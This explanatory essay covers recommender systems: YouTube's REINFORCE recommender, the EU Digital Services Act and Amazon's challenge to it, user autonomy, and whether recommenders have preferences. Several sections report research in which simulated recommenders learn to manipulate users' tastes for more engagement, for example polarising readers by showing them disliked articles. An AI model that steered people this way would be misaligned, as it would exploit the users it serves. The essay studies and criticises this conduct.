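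One way to meet the objection is to let people choose what their feeds show. X users can switch from the personalised feed to one with posts only from accounts they follow, although Social Media Today reports that X made the personalised feed the default. Finer controls might not help. Milli and colleagues cite research in which people often struggled to get recommendations that matched their stated preferences, even when they had controls meant for that purpose.

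## YouTube: a recommender trained on later rewards

YouTube has used a recommender whose training also counts what people watch in the hours after a recommendation, whereas Twitter's ranking scored each tweet by what a reader was likely to do with it. Chen, Beutel and colleagues explained how YouTube's system works and tested it on the live site in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018). All six authors worked at Google, which owns YouTube, and the system they describe is now about eight years old.

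### State, action and reward

In this use of reinforcement learning, an action is recommending a video, which the system picks from a catalogue of many millions.

The choice depends on the state, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer's history so far. A neural network updates the list each time she watches something, so the order of her viewing matters, as it does in Netflix's sequence models. Each video has its own list of numbers, and the system multiplies the two lists together much as Netflix's matrix factorisation does. It then turns the results into probabilities that add up to one across the catalogue. A good match might get a probability of 2%, and a poor match almost zero.

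The reward depends on what the viewer does, such as clicking or watching, and is zero for a video she ignores. Chen and colleagues describe the goal as "long term satisfaction", but they measure it by behaviour.

For each recommendation in the log, the system adds up the rewards that followed over the next four to ten hours. Training then raises the probability of making that recommendation to similar viewers, with a bigger increase for a higher total. This method is the REINFORCE algorithm in the paper's title.

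Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose video X would get 10 minutes of viewing now and none later, while video Y would get 6 minutes now and, on average, 8 minutes the next time the viewer opens the app. With a discount of 0.9, each later minute counts as 0.9 minutes, so Y scores 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 and X scores 10. The system therefore learns to favour Y, whereas a model that predicts only immediate viewing picks X. With a discount of 0.5, the two would tie. Chen and colleagues use the discount to make training less noisy, since what someone watches hours later depends on many things besides one recommendation.

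Y might be the first lesson of a guitar course, and the viewer comes back because she is pleased with her progress. Or it might be the first video about a feud between two celebrities, and she comes back to check for news, annoyed with herself for caring. In both cases she watches another 8 minutes and Y scores 13.2. For the scores to differ, the reward would have to include something else, such as whether she says a week later that she was glad she watched.

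If Y brought her back for 8 minutes on every later visit, its score would be 6 + 8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 78. A system that counts rewards far into the future therefore strongly favours whatever starts a habit. YouTube's system stopped counting after four to ten hours, so the guitar lesson got credit if she returned the same evening but not the following weekend.

### Learning from other recommenders' logs

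YouTube's engineers had no realistic simulation of viewers, so their system had to learn from logs, which mostly recorded what earlier recommenders had shown people. A chess program, by contrast, can learn by playing millions of games against itself.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points. The old recommender shows the worst video ten times as often as the best. A new system that learns from this log without any correction learns to choose each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It chooses the videos worth 5 and 6 points most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best video less than 5% of the time. Its choices average 5.5 points, the same as choosing at random.

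To correct for this, the engineers weight each logged recommendation by how much more likely the new system is to make that recommendation than the old one was. If the old recommender showed a video 2% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each logged showing counts five times. With this correction, the simulated system learns to choose the best video. YouTube capped the weights at about 20, because a rarely shown video that happened to do well once could otherwise dominate the training. When the engineers raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

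YouTube also shows people a page of videos at a time, and the correction so far is designed for choosing only one. In another simulation, one video is worth 10 points, one is worth 9 and eight are worth 1, and the system has two places to fill. The ordinary correction puts nearly all the probability on the best video and loses track of the fact that the runner-up is much better than the rest. The paper's "top-K" correction fixes this by multiplying each training step by

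K × (1 − p)^(K−1)

where K is the number of videos the system draws and p is the video's current probability. With K at 16, a video with almost no probability gets steps 16 times as large as before. A video with a probability of 20% gets steps about half as large, because it already has a 97% chance of turning up at least once in 16 draws. This leaves room for other videos. In the two-place simulation, the best video and the runner-up end up with roughly 60% and 40% of the probability, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which read the figures off a graph.

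### What the live tests measured

On the live site, the ordinary correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the videos the system had previously suggested most. Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were enjoying YouTube more. The top-K correction then raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%, and the paper presents both results together as an improvement too.

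Both readings may be right. But one change led people to watch more videos in about the same time, and the other led them to spend more time watching slightly fewer videos, so it isn't obvious which pattern goes with enjoyment. The engineers don't report asking any viewers whether they enjoyed what they watched.

The 0.85% also doesn't show how much YouTube gained by counting later rewards, because the recommenders for both groups in the test were trained on the same reward. They differed only in how the training corrected for the log. According to the survey, the gains from successive tests can't simply be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next.

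The system also had only partial control over what people saw. It was one of many programs that selected candidate videos, and a separate model ranked those candidates for the homepage. If this system selected the celebrity feud video, the ranking model could still put it in fortieth place.

### What YouTube has published since

More recent papers are about using language models in recommendation. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026) is about explanations that language models write for artist suggestions in YouTube Music, and *PLUM* (2025) is about adapting such models to recommendation at industrial scale. Neither topic shows whether YouTube still trains any part of its recommender on later viewing, so the 2018 paper is best read as a historical account.

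On 17 March 2026, YouTube began showing some viewers a pop-up that asked "Does this feel like AI slop?", with answers ranging from "not at all" to "extremely", according to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions*. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, had said in January that the company was working to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos. Some users suspected that YouTube wanted the answers to train its own video-making software.

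The question is about quality, though, and someone can enjoy a sloppy video or regret watching a well-made one. The feud video might well count as not sloppy.

### Russell's argument

Chen and colleagues treat viewers' shifting tastes as something the system has to keep up with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2019 that a recommender could also cause the shifts. On his account, a system trained to get clicks over time learns to make people more predictable, because it can then more reliably show them what they will click on. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and her co-author Charles Evans trace this concern to his book *Human Compatible* and a lecture from the same year.

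Suppose someone with mixed tastes clicks on half of what a recommender shows her, while someone who follows a single topic clicks on 80%. Turning her into a single-topic follower takes ten recommendations, and she clicks on only two of them. Over 100 recommendations, changing her tastes brings 74 clicks (2 from the first ten and 72 from the remaining 90), compared with 50 if the system leaves them alone. Over 12 recommendations, it brings fewer than 4, compared with 6. Changing her tastes therefore produces more clicks only if the system counts clicks over more than 20 recommendations.

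Nobody at the company has to intend this, and the system doesn't need any concept of a person, because training reinforces the recommendations that tend to come before high total rewards. Whether that makes the system an agent is a separate question. But the argument requires that recommendations change people's tastes in a way that brings more clicks, and that training can pick up the connection.

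YouTube's 2018 design made the connection hard to learn. A change in taste that took months to increase reward fell outside the window of four to ten hours. The correction for logged data was also simplified. A full correction would reweight everything that followed a recommendation to reflect what the new system would have shown next. Multiplying so many ratios together makes the estimates very unstable, so Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the recommendation itself. If a video increases later reward only when the new system follows it up in a particular way, training mostly credits the video with the rewards that came when older recommenders chose what to show next.

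Later researchers have tried to restore some of what this leaves out. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the YouTube method by multiplying the ratios over several steps. This should help training find sequences of recommendations that work together. Such a sequence might take someone from easy guitar pieces to harder ones, or gradually turn her into a follower.

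### Moving people towards easier tastes

Researchers can't directly observe how real viewers' tastes have changed, so they have tested Russell's argument on simulated viewers. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), which Russell co-authored, represents each viewer's taste and each item as a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing. The closer an item's direction is to the viewer's, the more she gets from it.

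Each simulated person starts with a taste near 130° on the circle. People choose slightly more consistently when their tastes are near 80° and much more consistently near 270°, and a recommender can get more engagement from people who choose consistently. Tastes change according to a model from economics, in which each person drifts towards tastes that suit what she expects the feed to offer, while giving some weight to her current tastes.

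The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then added up the value of the items people chose, using three measures of value: people's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
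|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the immediate one by moving people's tastes into one small region of the circle, far from where they began. Judged by their original tastes, the things people ended up choosing had slightly negative value. An ordinary engagement measure would not have shown this, because it uses people's current tastes. The immediate recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far, so a system can shift tastes without being trained on later rewards.

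The penalised recommender's training also gave weight to the measures in the other two columns, and it kept people much closer to their original tastes and to the tastes a random feed would have given them. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and few companies would willingly accept that loss.

A company doesn't know its users' true tastes, so the researchers also tested whether it could detect the problem from ordinary logs. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what people saw and chose, then used it to predict how tastes would shift under each recommender. The model ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty in the right order, but it overestimated the combined score of the one without the penalty, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company that ran this check before launch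 would have been warned about the problem, but the check would have understated it.

A random feed is a debatable standard for natural change. Someone who discovers baroque music through good recommendations and loves it for the rest of her life has moved away from where a random feed would have left her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, and intend it as a cautious way to flag changes for a closer look.

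They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase the recommender's reward. Without the especially predictable region at 270°, a recommender would have gained much less reward by moving users there. The result therefore shows that Russell's mechanism works when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold.

### Showing people what they dislike

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two.

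When the recommender shows people an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation, and they say it greatly simplifies the real effect.

Suppose each opposing article makes a person a fifth more likely to click on articles from their own side (an invented figure). If the recommender shows the strong left user only left-wing articles, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it shows her four right-wing articles first, her chance of clicking on each left-wing article rises from 40% to the maximum of 75%. The four right-wing articles get only 0.4 clicks, but the remaining 26 left-wing articles get 19.5, for a total of almost 20.

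The recommender had no description of this effect. It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried left-wing and centrist articles on left-wing users, which helped identify them. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the simulation doesn't polarise, mostly got centrist articles throughout. The recommender used the same strategy on kinds of user that weren't in its training.

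Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They say a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. The case of the strong left user clearly meets this definition, since without the polarising effect there would be no reason to show her a run of articles she dislikes.

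They also compared it with a much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It did about as well. In the invented example above, ten random articles would include about three right-wing ones, enough to raise her chance of clicking to about 70% by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well. The result is also encouraging, because a company that knew to look for deliberate polarisation might be able to avoid it with little loss of engagement.

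A recommender can change people's interests without harming them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), simulated users' interests also change with what they consume, but their satisfaction depends entirely on the quality of the item. A system that moves those users towards topics with better material therefore leaves them more satisfied. Counting later effects can lead to very different results, depending on what people are like and what the reward measures.

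### Systems that only predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a company may not avoid these problems by using a supervised model that only predicts the next click. A predictor can become more accurate by learning to predict people better or by making people easier to predict. Ordinary training usually hides the incentive to take the second route, because it corrects each prediction separately and gives no credit for what happens later.

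The simplest test involves no people. In each round, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose guessing zero normally produces 1 point of error per number, or 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 points of error but removes a whole point in the next round, so always doing so produces about 1.25 points of error per round.

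With ordinary training, the system almost never made the deliberately bad guess. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune models, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad guess, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate errors. A copy that happened to guess high had easier numbers to predict, so it scored well and survived.

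Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a game where a system could give up reward now to get more in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, which was supposed to make training count only immediate reward. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system with no population-based training still made the sacrifice 80–90% of the time. Because its current choice tended to match its previous one, sacrifices tended to coincide with high rewards from earlier sacrifices, and the training wrongly attributed those rewards to the current choice. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore later rewards.

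They also built a simple news recommender, a small network that learns to predict which type of article each type of user will click on. Showing users an article always increases their interest in that topic, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the users who were harder to predict had mostly stopped coming, and usually only one type of user was left.

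The researchers built this simulation so that users' interests drift whatever the recommender does. They tested whether the added selection increased the drift. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, it increased drift only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that level, it produced less drift than ordinary training. They also tried moving each copy between separate groups of users so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender.

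The ordinary way of running a recommender could have a similar effect to population-based training. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of a click predictor, keeps the ones whose users are most engaged after two months, and builds the next versions from those. A version may have done well because it predicts clicks better or because it turned its users into people who click more, and the company would keep it either way. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a recommender is harmless because each model in it predicts only the next click.

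### What people outside simulations do

Real recommendations can clearly influence people. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences, and the inflated ratings in the Amazon section are one example. But none of this shows that a company's system has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice.

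The YouTube tests ran for only days and recorded how much people watched, without checking whether their tastes had changed. The Facebook and Instagram experiment mentioned in the Twitter section, which ran for up to three months, is some evidence against rapid polarisation by a real feed. But a feed could change what people like to watch without changing their politics, and three months may be too short to see slow changes.

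In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Perhaps heavy use gives people a taste for algorithmic feeds, but people who already like them probably also spend more time on social media. Either would produce these results, so the survey doesn't show that the feeds changed people's tastes.

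The logs have the same problem. Suppose cooking makes up 5% of a woman's viewing in January and 60% in June. YouTube may have detected that she always liked cooking and shown her more of it. She may have moved into her first flat and needed to learn to cook. Or the recommendations may have given her an interest she would not otherwise have had. The log would show the same increase in cooking videos in all three cases.

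Kasirzadeh and Evans give a smaller example. Alice and Bob are students who each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records of them. If both are reading about national politics a year later, Alice has followed an interest she already had and Bob has acquired a new one, but their clicks don't show the difference.

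A long experiment could better show whether a recommender changes what people choose to watch. A company could randomly assign people to a recommender that counts only immediate viewing or to one that also counts later viewing, then show everyone the same varied page of videos after six months. If one group chose cooking videos 40% of the time and the other 25%, the recommenders would have caused the difference, because random assignment makes other causes, such as moving to a new flat, about equally common in both groups.

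Even this wouldn't show that the system learned to recommend cooking videos because converts watch more. It might have recommended them because people enjoyed them that evening, with the lasting change as a side effect. To tell which by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, you would have to know what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect people's tastes. You can remove that effect in a simulation and retrain the system, but you can't remove it from real viewers. A model of how tastes change, like the one Carroll and colleagues trained, might let you estimate the result if it were accurate enough about real people.

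Trying to prevent a recommender from influencing its users at all can stop it from adapting when their tastes change. One proposal is to estimate a person's tastes at the start and reward the system for recommendations that suit them, whatever she later clicks. This removes the reward for changing her tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep showing her very little of it. And if she took up the guitar because of video Y, it would keep recommending videos for someone who had never wanted to play.

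## Amazon and the European Union: recommendations without profiling, and user autonomy

European law gives people on the largest platforms the option of recommendations that don't depend on a profile of them, but it doesn't try to stop recommenders from influencing people. The rule is part of the Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022. Amazon has contested the rule in court since July 2023.

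### What the Act requires

Article 27 of the Act requires online platforms in general to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options people have for changing them. A shopper can then learn, for example, that her past purchases affect what she sees.

A list of parameters doesn't explain any particular recommendation. Milano and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a recommendation for a brand of dog food. A factual explanation would give the reason the system picked that brand for her. A counterfactual one would describe what could have led to a different result, for example that she wouldn't have seen dog food if she hadn't browsed dog collars. Explanations can also have side effects. If a shop tells people that it recommends an item because it is popular, more of them may want it, which makes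 it even more popular.

Article 38 also requires "very large online platforms" to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated use of personal data to evaluate a particular person, for example by predicting her interests, economic situation or behaviour.

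A bestseller list clearly counts as a recommendation without profiling under Article 38. A box on a kettle's product page that shows every visitor the same tea strainer seems to count too. Other customers' purchases produced the link between the two products, but the box involves no judgement about the person looking at it. Showing a customer strainers on the homepage because she bought a kettle last week, however, is profiling. Article 38 therefore still allows a good deal of collaborative filtering.

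### Amazon's case

In February 2023 Amazon published figures showing that its European store had more than 45 million monthly users, and in April the European Commission designated it a very large platform. Amazon didn't dispute the count, but argued that applying these duties to online shops breached its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. It asked the court to annul the designation, or at least to exempt it from Article 38 and from Article 39, which requires a public register of advertisements.

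Amazon also asked for a suspension of both duties until the court had decided. According to the law firm William Fry, it argued that the opt-out could make it permanently lose market share, because sellers might move to sales channels without the same rules. The court's president replied that Article 38 only lets users opt out of profiling and doesn't prohibit it, according to the blog EU Law Analysis (2023). In September 2023 he left the Article 38 duty in place but suspended the advertising register, Agence Europe reported. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the request for suspension in March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

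In November 2025, the General Court of the European Union dismissed Amazon's whole action in the main ruling, *Judgment of the General Court* (2025). Amazon had argued that online shops pose no "systemic" risk, because they don't depend on one another as banks do. The court answered that the word refers here to risks to society, which a platform can create on its own if it reaches enough people.

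Amazon argued that if its recommendations did not use profiling, customers would struggle to find the products most likely to interest them. It also argued that profiling helps small businesses, and that without it Amazon would have to promote better-known companies. Finally, it argued that the rule was meant to give people varied sources of information on social media, and that this purpose has little to do with shopping.

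The court replied that Article 38 doesn't stop anyone from using personalised recommendations, and that a shopper who dislikes the alternative can switch back. It concluded that the rule "cannot harm consumers" and strengthens their rights by giving them a say in what they see. On small businesses, the court said that large companies can make niche products too, and that Amazon hadn't explained why shoppers couldn't find such products by searching for particular features.

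"Cannot" is too strong, because a shopper might switch profiling off, forget about it, and spend months scrolling past things that don't suit her. Being able to switch back limits that harm but doesn't rule it out. Amazon's argument about small businesses was also stronger than the court allowed, since personalised rankings helped small sellers at Wayfair. But Article 38 affects only the people who opt out. If a seller earns $120 when every shopper sees a personalised list and $100 when nobody does, and 2% of shoppers opt out, the seller earns $119.60.

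EU legislators have broad discretion in consumer protection, so the General Court of the European Union asked only whether their choice to require an option without profiling was manifestly inappropriate. Its judgment therefore doesn't establish that the option makes shoppers better off. The court took the same approach to freedom of expression. According to its press release, *DSA* (2025), the option may restrict how Amazon presents products, but consumer protection justifies the restriction.

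Amazon has appealed the ruling, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. An appeal to the Court of Justice can raise only points of law, so this one won't settle whether shoppers benefit either.

### What autonomy requires

Letting people choose between recommendations with and without profiling might protect their autonomy, their capacity to form their own aims and act on them, even if it doesn't help them find better products. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity involves. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, draw on several accounts of it to work out how recommenders might threaten it.

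On one account, a person acts autonomously when she acts on motives she recognises as her own. Someone who buys running shoes because she wants to become a runner, and is glad that she wants this, meets the condition, but she wouldn't if she bought a fifth pair on impulse and wished she didn't have such impulses. A difficulty is that an addict who fully embraces his craving also seems to count as autonomous.

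Another account of autonomy requires people to respond to reasons. The runner does, because she would stop wanting the shoes if she learned that they would injure her knees. This account handles the addict better, but it needs a way to distinguish influences that undermine a person's judgement from the ordinary causes of everyone's behaviour. Other philosophers argue that people need real opportunities to act as well as inner capacities.

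Together, these accounts suggest that an autonomous shopper has adequate options, understands them well enough to weigh them, is not manipulated, and pursues aims she would endorse on reflection. Bonicalzi and colleagues doubt that any such list is complete, but even an incomplete list shows that a law could help with one requirement and not another.

People can be influenced and still be autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues stress that psychologists have found people's choices to depend heavily on their surroundings, even on trivial features of them. If a recommended video leads someone to take up the guitar, and she is glad of it, the choice is still hers even though the idea came from YouTube. A system undermines her autonomy when it overrides what she wants or uses methods that bypass her judgement.

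Recommendations may also affect how people see themselves. Someone who keeps getting recommendations for crime dramas may come to think of herself as a fan, although she had never cared much about them. Showing her the system's categories might not help her judge whether they fit. Milano and colleagues point out that machine-made categories may not match any description she would recognise, and that the system's model of her keeps changing as other people use the service.

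Autonomy is also a right that others must respect. Suppose a company's website shows a fake countdown to the end of a sale, and an experienced shopper ignores it. She still controls her decision, but the company has treated her as someone to exploit. Bonicalzi and colleagues separate these two senses of autonomy because a company can violate the right without reducing a person's capacity to make her own decisions.

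### Trading, nudging, deception and coercion

Understanding how a recommender's success depends on its users helps distinguish acceptable influence from other kinds. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) models this dependence as a repeated exchange. The software selects something to show, the user responds, and her response determines the software's reward. The software then updates its model of her and selects again. An ideal system would choose the output with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of each possible response's probability multiplied by its reward. Real systems mostly approximate this with learned shortcuts.

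Suppose a shop can put either of two blenders at the top of the page. The plain blender earns the shop $5 and is worth $20 more to the shopper than its price. The fancy one earns the shop $12 and is worth only $5 more to her than its price. She has a 30% chance of buying the plain blender if it is shown first, and a 10% chance of buying the fancy one if that is. The expected reward is $1.50 for the plain blender and $1.20 for the fancy one, so the system shows her the plain one first. Both sides gain, which Burr and colleagues call trading.

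Suppose the shop can also preselect the fancy blender when she opens the page. Many people leave preselected options alone, and her chance of buying it rises to 20%. The expected reward from the fancy blender becomes $2.40, so the system switches to it. This is nudging, which relies on people's habits and mental shortcuts without misleading them or significantly changing what they pay. Burr and colleagues mention a real example in which Amazon favoured the Kindle edition of a book over the paperback.

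If the page falsely claims that the fancy blender crushes ice, her chance of buying it might rise to 25%, for an expected reward of $3. This is deception, because she is choosing sensibly but from false information. If the shop hides the plain blender from anyone who hasn't joined its paid membership scheme, that is coercion, which Burr and colleagues define broadly as blocking an action or attaching conditions to it.

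A streaming service can do all of these things too:

| Influence | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | What the viewer wants | The service suggests a series that she goes on to enjoy |
| Nudging | Habits and shortcuts | The next episode starts unless she stops it |
| Deception | Beliefs about an option | The picture for a film shows a star who has one line in it |
| Coercion | The available options | She can't start the film until she has watched an advertisement |

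The line between free choice and coercion can be hard to draw. Burr and colleagues describe a German antitrust case about whether Facebook had used its popularity to force people to accept its terms on personal data. Users could refuse the terms and leave, but leaving might have cut them off from their friends.

The blender system moved from trading to nudging because nudging began to bring in more money, while its objective stayed the same. Burr and colleagues call such software an agent with goals of its own, but their classification requires only that the software's reward depend on what the user does.

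Clicks may show only what people can't resist. In 2012 Hensinger and colleagues trained a model on the most-clicked stories from six news outlets, including the BBC. The model scored tabloids such as the *Daily Mirror* as more appealing to the BBC's audience than the BBC itself, although these readers had gone to the BBC. The model used only headlines and short descriptions, so its scores may reflect how tempting the headlines were rather than which newspaper people would prefer to read. Still, a feed that followed those scores would have steered BBC readers towards tabloid stories they hadn't gone looking for.

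### What the option changes, and what it leaves alone

Article 38 most directly addresses a mild form of coercion. Burr and colleagues consider it coercive for a service to demand personal data in return for access. If a store offers only personalised recommendations, customers have to accept profiling to get any. Article 38 removes that condition, but it doesn't stop the store from recording what customers buy.

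Recommendations without profiling also protect people from nudges based on their personal traits. Burr and colleagues cite studies by Matz and colleagues, covering 3.5 million people, that matched persuasive messages to people's extraversion or openness to experience. Matched messages brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. The studies tailored the wording of the messages, so the increase probably came more from persuasion than from offering people better products. A recommender with no profile of a shopper can't adapt to her personality in this way.

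But a shopper who switches profiling off loses the trades along with the nudges, because the record that shows which sales pitch works on her also shows that she likes plain blenders. The experiments at Alibaba and Wayfair suggest that losing the trades matters.

Much of a shop's influence doesn't require a profile of the customer. The shop can preselect the fancy blender for every visitor, tell them all that it crushes ice, or rank everyone's lamps by profit margin. The tilt towards Amazon's own stock that Chen and Tsai found depended on who was selling the product, regardless of who was looking at it. And if personalised lists lead the Elvis hotel to raise its price, a traveller who has switched profiling off pays more too.

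Opting out also does not make a person unknown to the system. Milano and colleagues explain that a system with enough data from other people may build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has shared very little. A company or an outside observer might also take a person's privacy settings as a sign that she has something to hide.

Article 38 requires platforms to offer an option without profiling, but not to make it the default. Suppose a store leaves profiling on and 3% of shoppers turn it off. The other 97% may like personalised lists, or they may not know they have a choice. The store could test this by turning profiling off by default for some randomly chosen shoppers. If only 40% of them turned profiling on, then about 57% of shoppers would keep whichever setting they were given. The store couldn't tell from their settings what those people want.

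Making the unprofiled list the default wouldn't avoid this problem, since it would also be a nudge. As Burr and colleagues note, a shop has to present its products in some way. The shop could ask each new customer to choose, but customers may hurry through one more pop-up without much thought.

Milano and colleagues object more generally that protections of this kind shift responsibility to the user. She has to know about the setting, find it and understand what it does. People who are good at this get more protection, although those who aren't may need it more.

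### Whether good recommendations enlarge autonomy

Amazon's complaint that its customers would struggle to find what they want may be self-serving, but it has a serious argument behind it. People have limited time and attention, and a shopper who has to look through 400 lamps is not obviously freer than one who sees twelve that suit her. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that filtering out irrelevant options can make it easier for people to act on their own goals, and that a recommender can also show them worthwhile things they would never have thought of.

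A list without profiling isn't neutral either, because it often favours products that are already popular, which is hardest on people with unusual needs. A left-handed guitarist who opens a page of bestselling guitars will probably see right-handed ones. She can type "left-handed" into the search bar, as the court suggested people could do for niche products, but this works only if she knows what to ask for.

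Personal data can help people resist temptation. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that reminds people of a bedtime they have committed to, at a moment when it predicts the reminder will work. Similarly, if someone tells a streaming service on Sunday that she wants to watch two episodes a night, on Tuesday it could stop after the second. This nudge relies on data about her and helps her do what she had decided to do.

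So profiling can serve autonomy, depending on how the system decides what to leave out. A shopper would probably accept a rule that hides lamps too large for her table, but she would be less likely to accept one that hides lamps on which the shop makes little money. She can't tell from the page alone which rule produced the twelve lamps she sees. Article 27 could help if the description of the main parameters is specific enough.

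The option in Article 38 can also matter to someone who never uses it. If she knows she could switch to an unprofiled list and decides to keep the personalised one, she has chosen it. Offering the choice also respects her right to decide, which is a reason for the rule even if it improves hardly anyone's shopping. But neither benefit reaches people who have never heard of the option. The option also does little for a viewer who stays up until two watching a series he no longer enjoys. He would have to give up useful suggestions along with the tempting ones, and the next episode could still play automatically.

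### Duties on the platform

Other parts of the Act put the burden on the company. The judgment lists the risks that very large platforms must assess, including harm to consumer protection and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms may then have to change the design of their services, and they must pay for an independent audit. If an endless supply of suggestions harmed viewers' sleep, these rules would give regulators a reason to demand a different design, so that viewers would not each have to find a setting.

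Regulators would first need evidence of harm. In 2018, Burr and colleagues seriously considered whether repeated rewards from recommender systems could lead to addiction, but found too little research to tell. They cite survey data in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64% of users regretted their use of it. Regret is a sign that people aren't doing what they would endorse on reflection, but it falls well short of addiction.

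The Act should make some of this evidence easier to get. The advertising register must list who is behind each advertisement and the main criteria for targeting it. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. They could compare, for example, how often people return products they bought from personalised and unprofiled lists. For a fair comparison, though, the platform would have to assign the default at random, because people who switch profiling off probably differ from those who don't.

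## Whether any of these systems has preferences

Regulators can measure what a recommender does to people without deciding whether it wants anything. But many people say that recommenders want things, and Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman call them agents with goals of their own. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to have a preference. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have answered this in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about the recommenders at Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and YouTube.

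### Ranking options consistently

In decision theory, a preference is little more than a consistent ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) cites theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage that connect rules like this one to a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Anyone whose choices follow all the rules acts as if she were maximising the expected value of those numbers.

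A recommender that sorts items by score ranks them consistently, and its scores can serve as a utility function. Economists require little more than consistent rankings to infer people's preferences from their choices, so it may seem arbitrary to require more of software.

If a system has preferences whenever its behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal, then almost any system has them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20°. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because no choice is better than another. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has some description, possibly a trivial one, on which it pursues a goal as well as its beliefs allow. Because the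 observer chooses both the beliefs and the goal, a website that advertises garden hoses to everybody counts as perfectly rational if the observer describes it as believing that everybody needs a hose and aiming to help.

Observers can also explain away apparent inconsistencies. Suppose a film site scores two thrillers at 9 and 8 and a comedy at 5, but never shows two films of the same kind together. When a page has one space left, the site chooses the second thriller over the comedy, unless the first thriller is already on the page, in which case it chooses the comedy. These choices seem inconsistent until the observer treats the site as ranking whole pages rather than individual films.

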